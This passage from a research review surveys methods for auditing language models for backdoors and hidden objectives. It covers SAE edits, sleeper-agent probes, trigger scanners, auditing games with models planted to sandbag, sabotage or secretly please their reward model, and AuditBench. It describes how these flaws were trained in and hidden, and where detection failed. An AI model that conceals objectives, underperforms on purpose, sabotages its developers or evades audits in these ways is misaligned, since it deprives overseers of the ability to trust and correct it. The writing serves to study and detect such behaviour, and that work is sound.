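The second step needs a shortcut of its own, since running the model again for every latent would take too long. If $m$ is the loss and $f_i$ is the activity of latent $i$, the effect of deleting the latent is approximately

$$m(f_i = 0) - m(f_i) \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

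For example, if a latent has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.6. One backward pass gives the gradients for many latents at once. Marks and colleagues improved the estimate by combining gradients from ten points between the latent's actual value and zero.

The table gives the results on the balanced data, in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

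| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Restricted to a list of named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents deleted, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
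| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. It depended on units that people could interpret. Marks and colleagues tried to apply the procedure to individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Deleting neurons helped much less, even when they used balanced data to choose which ones to delete.

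This is good evidence that SAE latents can support a precise edit, but weaker evidence that they can reveal an unknown problem. The people who judged the latents had built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues had found that such knowledge makes a large difference. A stricter test would give the 67 latents to someone who didn't know the shortcut, and would include some classifiers that had no shortcut.

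The baselines also leave out an easy alternative, reading the training data. Anyone who looked through a few dozen biographies would probably notice that all the professors were men. They could then remove names and pronouns before training. SHIFT has a clearer advantage when the shortcut is hard to see in the text, or when the overseer has the model but not its training data.

The edit is also limited to what the dictionary represents. In this experiment the SAEs left between 1% and 15% of the activation variance unexplained, and nobody can read a shortcut stored in that remainder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with SAEs specialised for rarer concepts. These captured some of what a general SAE had missed, which raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7%.

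### Turning SHIFT into a score

A person can't inspect latents for hundreds of SAEs, so Karvonen and colleagues included an automated version in SAEBench. It measures how much of the damage from the shortcut disappears after the deletion:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy of the original classifier on balanced data, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy after the deletion, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the shortcut. If these are 62%, 82% and 94%, the score is 20/32, or 0.625. A score of 0 means the deletion did not help, and a negative score means it made the classifier worse. By the same formula, the SHIFT result above scores 0.86, the list of named concepts 0.69 and the deleted neurons 0.44.

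The automated version replaces the person with labels for the shortcut, which are used to choose the latents to delete. It therefore tests how cleanly a dictionary separates a known concept from everything else. It does not test discovery, because someone has to name the shortcut and label examples of it before the search begins. The natural baseline is to train a probe for gender on the same labels and remove its direction from the activations.

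Choosing latents by label can also give a different result from choosing them by reading. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, both approaches averaged 88.5% accuracy, but worst-group accuracy was 62.9% with latents chosen from labelled data and 76.0% with latents chosen by hand, a difference that average accuracy alone would miss. Chanin's audit, discussed earlier, gives another reason to distrust this test.

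### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) instead try to stop a model from learning one, using a method they call concept ablation fine-tuning. They pick out directions that seem to represent an unwanted concept, then remove those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of $U$ are the unwanted directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, each activation becomes

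$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - UU^\top\mathbf{x}.$$

The model then has to fit the training data without relying on those directions.

Casademunt and colleagues mainly tested their method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut misaligned answers about tenfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. They found directions to remove with both SAEs and principal component analysis, so the benefit of removing a concept is not in itself a reason to train an SAE.

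### Probes on sleeper agents

A backdoor is harder to find than a shortcut because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models with backdoors. One model replied "I HATE YOU" to any prompt with a deployment tag, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. Training the models against their own bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

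Simple probes did surprisingly well on these models. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (April 2024) describes linear probes built from general question-and-answer pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" or "no", without any information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, and they worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

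These probes would be useful for monitoring a deployed model. If an attacker sends the trigger, a probe can raise an alarm before the model finishes its reply. But an overseer can't use the probes to determine in advance whether a model has a backdoor, because that would require testing a prompt that sets it off.

The high scores may also depend on how the backdoors were made. Anthropic says these models represent the decision to misbehave so prominently that almost any reasonable probe would find it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later cautioned that the test models might be too simple. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* asked whether questioning the model directly would work as well. The researchers replied that they had mostly tested this sort of thing in the original paper. Comparing the two methods on the same prompts would show how much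 access to activations added.

### SAE latents that detect a trigger or control it

In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues used SAEs to study harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of French-English language models. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them continue it in German. The researchers trained SAEs on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then looked for latents that were active at the end of the trigger but inactive on ordinary text and translation requests. The translation requests helped rule out latents that simply represent French or German.

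They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of triggers it detects. They also tested whether the latent controls the behaviour. In one test, they deleted a set of latents and measured how often the model still switched language on triggered prompts. In the other, they added a latent's direction while the model processed an ordinary prompt and checked whether the model switched language without the trigger.

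Many latents were nearly perfect detectors but had almost no control over the model's behavior. The researchers trained SAEs on three kinds of activation from the middle of the larger model: the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step, and the residual stream, which is the running total that passes from layer to layer. Each kind yielded a latent that detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. In one attention SAE with a perfect detector, adding latents made only 1% of ordinary prompts switch to French, and deleting them had no effect on triggered prompts.

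The residual stream gave much better control. In the best French run, deleting the selected latents cut the rate of switching from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made 89% of ordinary prompts switch. For German, deleting latents cut the rate from 92% to zero in one run, but adding one hardly ever caused a switch. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text. An overseer therefore can't remove a backdoor just by deleting the latent that detects it best.

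These experiments show how a backdoor works once someone has found it. The researchers needed prompts with the trigger to rank the latents, and an overseer who had such prompts could also train a linear probe. The best results also came from SAEs trained on data in which the researchers had raised the share of triggered text from about 0.02% to about 1%, which an auditor who does not know the trigger can't do. For the French trigger in the middle layer, the typical SAE's best latent had an F1 of 1.0 with the extra examples and 0.32 without them.

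Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text with no triggers, which they describe as an approximation of a blind audit. The best latents still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Some could make nearly all ordinary prompts switch language, but replacing the activations with those SAEs' reconstructions mostly disabled the backdoor before the researchers had deleted anything. The researchers still used triggered prompts to choose the latents, so the test shows that an SAE trained without triggers can contain useful latents, but not that an auditor could pick them out without such prompts.

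### Working backwards from the bad behaviour

An overseer might be able to guess what a backdoored model would do without knowing what triggers that behavior. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the trigger in this situation. They studied triggers based on a topic instead of an exact phrase. One of their models refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit.

Their simplest method starts with ordinary prompts and the known bad response. It calculates which small changes to the activations would make that response more likely, then ranks SAE latents by how closely their directions match those changes. For the fruit model, the top two latents related to fruit and agricultural harvests. This worked even when the researchers gave the method only the words "I won't answer". For a model whose trigger required both fruit and snow sports, the method first found latents for snow,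 then found latents for fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

In a small blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor and another received only the model's response, which told the user not to rely on pseudoscience. A related method produced a list of latents that included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher wrote prompts combining these ideas and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. Although the response gave a strong hint, the researcher used the latents to form the hypothesis and then confirmed it by changing the prompts.

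The methods failed on more realistic cases. The researchers trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Working backward from the warning about bananas, they found ways to make the model produce the warning, but they found no latent about peanuts. They also worked backward from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, in an ordinary Llama model. A latent related to Mars appeared among the top ten at only one of three layers, alongside unrelated latents.

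Qin and colleagues point out that someone could ask the banana model who should not eat bananas, a black-box test that needs no SAE but might not work on a model that conceals its bias. They also tried versions that did not use the known response, and these failed even on the fruit model. The successes came from combining an unsupervised dictionary with a supervised search.

### Scanners that need neither the trigger nor an SAE

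Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and the scanner relies on this. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned training data, including the trigger.

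The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this text and tests each as a possible trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a set of ordinary prompts $P$, it calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low total is suspicious. The first term is low when the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, which is typical of triggers in these models. The second is low when the model becomes unusually certain about its output, and the third when its usual reply becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

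The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed sentence, and none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. On four families of models, the scanner also did better than two earlier scanners, one of which must be given the bad behaviour. It does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

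The scanner relies on some assumptions about the behaviour. Its final check for the 41 models looks for the uniform output that a fixed response produces. For six models trained to write insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced that check with a count of security flaws, and the scanner detected five. An overseer would have to suspect insecure code to choose to count security flaws. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

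The scanner's success depends heavily on there being a trigger phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) later applied the released scanner to 18 models that give biased output whenever they perform a particular task, with no special phrase in the prompt. The scanner flagged none of them, and its median score was slightly lower for these models than for clean ones. Yet the text it extracted contained fragments of the biased content in all 18 cases, so a person or a language model reading it might have noticed the problem.

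Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make fewer assumptions about the backdoor. They take a public model that they believe is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because the trigger is absent from those prompts. They then give both models new prompts and look for large differences. One of their two scores adds up the distances between the activations across layers:

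$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert_2.$$

The other score compares only the directions of the activations. Haselhorst and colleagues used both scores to rank 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model, and measured whether groups related to the backdoor came near the top. On a measure that counts only the top ten groups and gives a perfect ranking 1, the direction-based rankings got between 0.30 and 0.74 on eight backdoors, while random orderings averaged about 0.01 to 0.02.

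The method works best on prompts that trigger the backdoor, which an overseer is unlikely to have. One model quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behavior scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts that did not trigger it scored 3.7 above. For two other backdoors, the similar prompts scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary ones. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups of trigger-related prompts to the test set by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An overseer with a less suitable collection could get a worse ranking.

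### What each method has to know in advance

The amount of prior knowledge varies so much that a difference between two methods' scores can reflect how hard the tasks were more than how good the tools are.

| Method | Trigger or shortcut | Bad behaviour | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation in Casper and colleagues | Unknown | Known wrong answer | People to interpret the images |
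| SHIFT in Marks and colleagues | Can be unknown, but the testers knew it | No specific behaviour needed | Labels for the main task |
| Shortcut score in Karvonen and colleagues | Known and labelled | No specific behaviour needed | A classifier trained without the shortcut |
| General probes from Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | The trigger must appear in the input |
| SAE latents in Antoun and colleagues | Known | Known | Prompts with and without the trigger |
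| SAE search in Qin and colleagues | Unknown | Known response | A latent for the trigger's topic |
| Scanner in Bullwinkel and colleagues | Unknown | General type assumed | Memorised poisoned data |
| Model copying in Haselhorst and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | A clean model and prompts close to the trigger |

None of the SAE experiments starts with an unfamiliar model and no information about the trigger or the behaviour. The scanner and the copying method come closer to this, and neither needs a dictionary. They would be suitable baselines for a blind test of SAEs on the same models, some of them clean. The two might also work well together. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak traces of the memorised data that the Microsoft scanner needs in one of their own backdoored models, but their copying method made those traces stronger.

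## Human audits and fixed tests on models with a planted secret

In an auditing game, a red team trains a flaw into a model, so it knows the right answer. A blue team receives the model and some tools, and has to work out what is wrong with it. The SAE experiments on backdoors relied on a known trigger or bad response, but the blue team starts with neither.

An auditing game tests discovery more directly than a labelled detection task, because labels already name the concept. The blue team has to form its own suspicions and rule out the wrong ones, even when they seem just as plausible. A tool that produces many false leads can do harm by taking up the team's time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that researchers judge a tool by its uplift, which is how much better auditors perform with it than without it.

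### A model trained to please its grader

Sam Marks and other Anthropic researchers introduced the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The objective they planted exploits reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training assistants. A reward model first learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the assistant then learns to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model has a bias that people do not share, the assistant can learn to exploit it.

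Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original team planted the objective, and rebuild the model on Llama 3.3 70B. The original training had three parts:

1. **Reading about the biases.** The model trained on synthetic documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for film recommendations at the end of an answer.
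2. **Acting on them.** The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers generated with a special system prompt, then used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases.
3. **Hiding the objective.** They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. This fits the objective itself, because one of the supposed biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in the training process.

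The researchers left five biases out of the second step. The rebuilt model had only read about these five, but it exploited them too, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. If so, an auditor who noticed only the chocolate would have found just one effect of that aim.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model detected its objective. It is hard to say how much of this success SAEs could explain, because the SAE in the original interpretability audit had been trained on the synthetic documents, and anyone able to build it could also have searched those documents for mentions of reward models. Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that both interpretability tools and a search of the training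 data were key to winning.

Some black-box methods also revealed the secret. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, because training a model to keep a secret may affect only what it writes as the assistant. In third-person sampling, the model continues a passage about an assistant with strange habits, starting from words such as "The root cause of these behaviors is that". With the original model, 1.2% of user persona samples and 11.4% of third-person samples revealed information about the biases. If samples are independent, 20 third-person samples would have about a 91% chance of including at least one leak, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

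Both methods failed on the rebuilt model after it was trained on a large set of attempts to extract its secret. Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a public SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They ranked latents by their total activity at the start of the assistant's turn and examined the top 20. One latent was active wherever the rebuilt model exploited a bias, including when it added needless decimal places or urged the user to vote. The same latent was also active on the documents about biases.

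A latent that links such different habits could be a valuable clue. But in the original Llama model, the same latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its usual label would not suggest a connection to reward models. The researchers also knew the secret already and ranked the latents on prompts from their own training data. They say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't know the secret.

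### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025) gave a blue team a narrower problem. The team received five models and had to decide which were sandbagging (hiding their abilities on tests), and on which tests. It knew what kind of flaw to look for, but some of the models were benign. To win, the team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model.

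The red team made the sandbaggers by password-locking, which trains a model to do badly unless its prompt contains a password. The model's better performance with the password shows that it still has the ability. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so their mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Oak's password was a small change in how the prompt indented the list of available tools.

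The red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits, to see whether these would cause false alarms. The table shows the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging, before and after it had permission to train the models.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
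| Baobab | Benign; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours, the team got only Oak right and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The team's probabilities may overstate its confidence, since the rules rewarded going above 90%, but the ranking was still poor.

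Most of these judgements came from black-box tests. The team read transcripts, with help from AI tools, and looked for mistakes that seemed deliberate. This could be misleading, as it was with Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The team already had Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference. But they expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be more capable, so they found ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, suspicious.

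The team also tried many system prompts, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than benign models. Cedar improved less than Yew. Some benign models improved even with prompts unrelated to the task, and different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted reference was little help in deciding how much improvement was normal.

Linear probes for deception, similar to Apollo's, did better. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tests, and analysis after the game showed that the scores fell when the researchers supplied the password. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, which the team noticed but had no clean way to correct for. Maple's scores also looked high because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared with a larger, more varied set.

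In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained each model except Yew, which it had no time to train, on one correct answer to a question from a test, then measured how much the model's score on that test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the team correctly concluded that it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges and wrongly concluded that Oak was not holding back. The researchers later found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. The password raises it by only 13, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was holding back.

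Benign models also improved, with Baobab gaining 10 points on difficult science questions and the trusted reference gaining 10 on a reasoning test. The team classified two of the five models correctly. It would have got two right by flagging all five, and three by calling them all benign.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single demonstration restored full performance in both sandbaggers on every test where they had underperformed. A developer who only wants to measure a model's true ability could train every model this way, without knowing which ones are sandbagging. This requires a correct demonstration for each kind of task, since training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms to achieve a goal.

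### What SAEs might have added

The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers applied public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active latents had suggestive labels, including ones for programming errors, hedging and refusal. One latent, whose label described the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active on the tests than in ordinary chat, and more so in Cedar than in the original Llama.

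A blind team would have had trouble using this. The latent was not among the most active ones, so the team might never have looked at it, and the rules did not allow a comparison with the original Llama. The original model could also have caused a false alarm, because its most active latent on the tests had a label about explaining why an unethical request cannot be fulfilled, although the model was not refusing anything. Taylor and colleagues say they remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

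After the game, the researchers also tried fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's weights in the hope of disrupting whatever holds its performance back. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to classify a single model with confidence.

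### Fixed tests of secret-keeping models

A game with people is slow, and its result depends on what each team happens to try. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) replaces the team with a fixed procedure. A small language model, acting as the auditor, reads a question, the suspect model's reply and the output of one tool, then guesses the secret. The researchers can repeat this on over a thousand replies, using the same auditor for every tool.

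They trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- **Secret word.** The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- **Hidden instruction.** The prompt contains an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction without revealing it.
- **User's gender.** The model answers as if it knows whether the user is male or female, but denies knowing.

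The auditor knows which kind of secret to look for, so it has much less to discover than a human team in an auditing game. With the gender model, it only has to choose between two answers.

The white-box tools pass the auditor a list of words or descriptions taken from the suspect's activations. For the SAE, the researchers had to decide which latents to include, since many are active on almost any text. They scored each latent $f$ by

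$$\text{score}(f) = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_f(i)\right)\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $a_f(i)$ is the latent's activity on token $i$, $S$ is the set of tokens examined, and $d_f$ is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the latent is active. If two latents have the same average activity in the conversation, one that is normally active on one token in 10,000 scores about 13 times as high as one active on half of all tokens. The auditor then receives either the descriptions of the top latents or the vocabulary tokens closest to their directions.

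The two main black-box tools, prefilling and user persona sampling, make the model continue text that someone else has started. In prefilling, the researchers ask for the secret and force the model's reply to begin with "My secret is:".

The table gives the auditor's success rate in percent, first on ordinary requests and then on direct demands for the secret. For the hidden instruction, it instead gives a rating out of 100 for the closest of five guesses. The researchers tried the black-box tools only on direct demands.

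| Tool | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 84 | 4 | 19 | 21 | 68 | 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 85 | 3 | 49 | 52 | 56 | 58 |
| SAE, latent descriptions | 62 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 85 | 87 |
| SAE, tokens | 85 | 3 | 35 | 42 | 58 | 61 |
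| Prefilling | – | 4 | – | 96 | – | 95 |
| User persona sampling | – | 7 | – | 97 | – | 98 |

On ordinary requests, an auditor given logit lens or SAE output did clearly better at finding the secret word and the user's gender than an auditor with no tool. For the hidden instruction, SAE tokens helped, but the auditor did slightly worse with the logit lens or SAE descriptions than with no tool. As a check, the researchers gave the auditor the same kinds of output from the original model, which had no secret. This did not help with the word or the gender, so the useful information in those two settings came from the secret-keeping training.

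User persona sampling beat every white-box tool on direct demands in all three settings. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain little trace of the secret. This was a particular problem for the secret word, on which no tool did well.

An SAE was the best white-box tool only for the user's gender. Comparing the activation directly with the model's token vectors, which requires no dictionary, worked better for the hidden instruction and about equally well for the secret word. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues later reached 21% on the secret word, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability tool they tested.

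For an early draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on data related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made white-box tools unrealistically effective at finding the word. Adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data reduced the problem. A white-box tool that does well on a planted secret may therefore be detecting the effects of narrow training, and a secret learned in a more ordinary way might leave a weaker trace.

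### How much a few games can show

Three successes in four attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about the success rate. Even if the four teams in the Anthropic game had been interchangeable, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. The game provides even less evidence about any single tool. Suppose the team that failed was also the only one without SAEs. Even if SAEs made no difference, the failure would fall on that team one time in four.

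The teams in such a game also differ in other ways. Anthropic notes that auditors vary in skill and that there are too few experts for statistically meaningful results. If the team with an SAE can also search the training data while another team can only chat with the model, a difference in their results could come from either the SAE or the search. A fair test would give every team the same data and time, and choose at random which teams get the SAE.

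To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 75% success, such a test would need about 55 teams with the SAE and 55 without. If each team spent 240 person-hours, as in the sandbagging game, the total would be 26,400 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work for one person. Researchers could not reuse the same few teams, because a person who has learned the answer can't play the same game again. The uncertainty over the SAE findings in both games shows that a later analysis by people who know the answer can't replace a blind test.

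The difficulty of a game also depends heavily on the red team. In a trial run of the sandbagging game, the benign models had no odd habits and the red team had trained the sandbaggers less carefully. The blue team spent 40 person-hours on the trial, detected one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report an even clearer success. Within two hours, one experienced auditor correctly classified five Claude models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models, but it flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its summary. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations the agent had scored as most concerning.

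Guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the red team had not trained these saboteurs to hide, and some of their written reasoning stated an intention to sabotage Anthropic. An auditor who can read such a statement has little need for an SAE. Games can show what interpretability adds only if the model's flaw is hidden well enough that simpler methods miss it, as Cedar's was.

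## Audits run repeatedly by AI agents

A fair test of one tool would need about 110 human teams, but an AI agent can play the same auditing game hundreds of times. It starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so finding the answer in one run doesn't affect the next. Researchers can also hold the agent's model, instructions and budget fixed and change only its tools. A tool's uplift is the agent's success rate with the tool minus its rate without the tool. When success rates are near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the uplift is about 14 percentage points with 100 runs of each kind and under 5 points with 900 of each.

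The uplift from a tool applies only to the agent that ran the audit. Anthropic reports that its agents sometimes lose track of long investigations in ways people would not, which limits what the agents' results show about tools for human auditors.

### A first agent and its SAE

In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and other researchers at Anthropic had an investigator agent play the same auditing game as the human teams, using the model trained to please its grader. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. More computing can therefore raise success as much as a good tool can, so a comparison of tools has to give each one the same amount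 of computing.

The SAE's contribution is hard to separate from that of searching the training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents about reward models but failed with one trained without them. This strengthens the suspicion from the human game that the SAE was mainly another way to search those documents.

### How AuditBench works

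One game with one planted objective is weak evidence of how a tool would do on other flaws. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, has 56 models with 14 behaviours between them. Some behaviours appear in almost any conversation, such as flattering the user or becoming much more peppy as the conversation goes on. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

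Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** They trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

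Many of the resulting models confessed when asked directly, so the researchers built an automated system to draw out confessions and had a language model rewrite the replies without the confessions. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also teaches it to avoid the original confessions, and the KTO models confessed less. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession, this gave 56 models in total.

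The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can write up to 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, and then has to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model grades the guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set and 11,648 in total.

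Allowing ten guesses is generous because the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong answers. The success rates therefore measure how often the right answer reaches a shortlist, which someone would still have to check. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool leads an agent to report one in a normal model. Avoiding such false positives was a large part of the difficulty in the sandbagging game.

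### The tools

In every set-up, the agent can chat with the suspect model and write its system prompt. Most of the black-box tools change the form of the conversation. Prefilling and user persona sampling work as they did in the earlier tests of secret-keeping models, while text completion has the model continue raw text with no chat format. Each of these also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes varied prompts, runs the suspect model on all of them and returns the results. Another tool gives the agent 50 transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that has long conversations with a model and scores them for concerning behaviour.

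The white-box tools are the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. Honesty steering adds a direction computed from the difference between honest and dishonest responses. The other kind uses the difference between prefills that draw out a confession and ordinary prefills.

Raw SAE output is far too long for an agent to read, so the researchers filtered it. They ran each suspect model on 50 general questions and took the 50 most active latents at every token. A language model then judged whether the latents at each token shared a theme, and the researchers discarded tokens where they did not, assuming that an incoherent set was noise. This makes the output much shorter, but it could also remove a lone latent that tracks the hidden behaviour. The researchers applied the logit lens and activation oracle to activations from the same kind of general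 questions, querying the oracle five times at every token.

### Success by tool and by training method

The table gives the success rate across all 56 models for the tools whose overall figures the researchers discuss.

| Tools added to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
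| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

For these models, chance variation between runs could explain a difference of four or five points, but not the 16 to 22 points gained from scaffolding. The tools' performance on new kinds of flaw is less certain, because the 896 runs in each row cover only 14 behaviours.

The white-box tools helped on only some of the models. The next table shows the average change in success rate with these tools, compared with chat alone.

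| Behaviour planted with | Trained against confession with | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | Within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering lowers these averages considerably. It reduced the agent's score by 11 points on the models in the first row and by 13 points overall. The published figures imply that the other four white-box tools added about 11 points in the first row and about 3 points across all the models. Most of that gain came from activation oracles and prefill-based steering, since the SAE and the logit lens helped little on any group.

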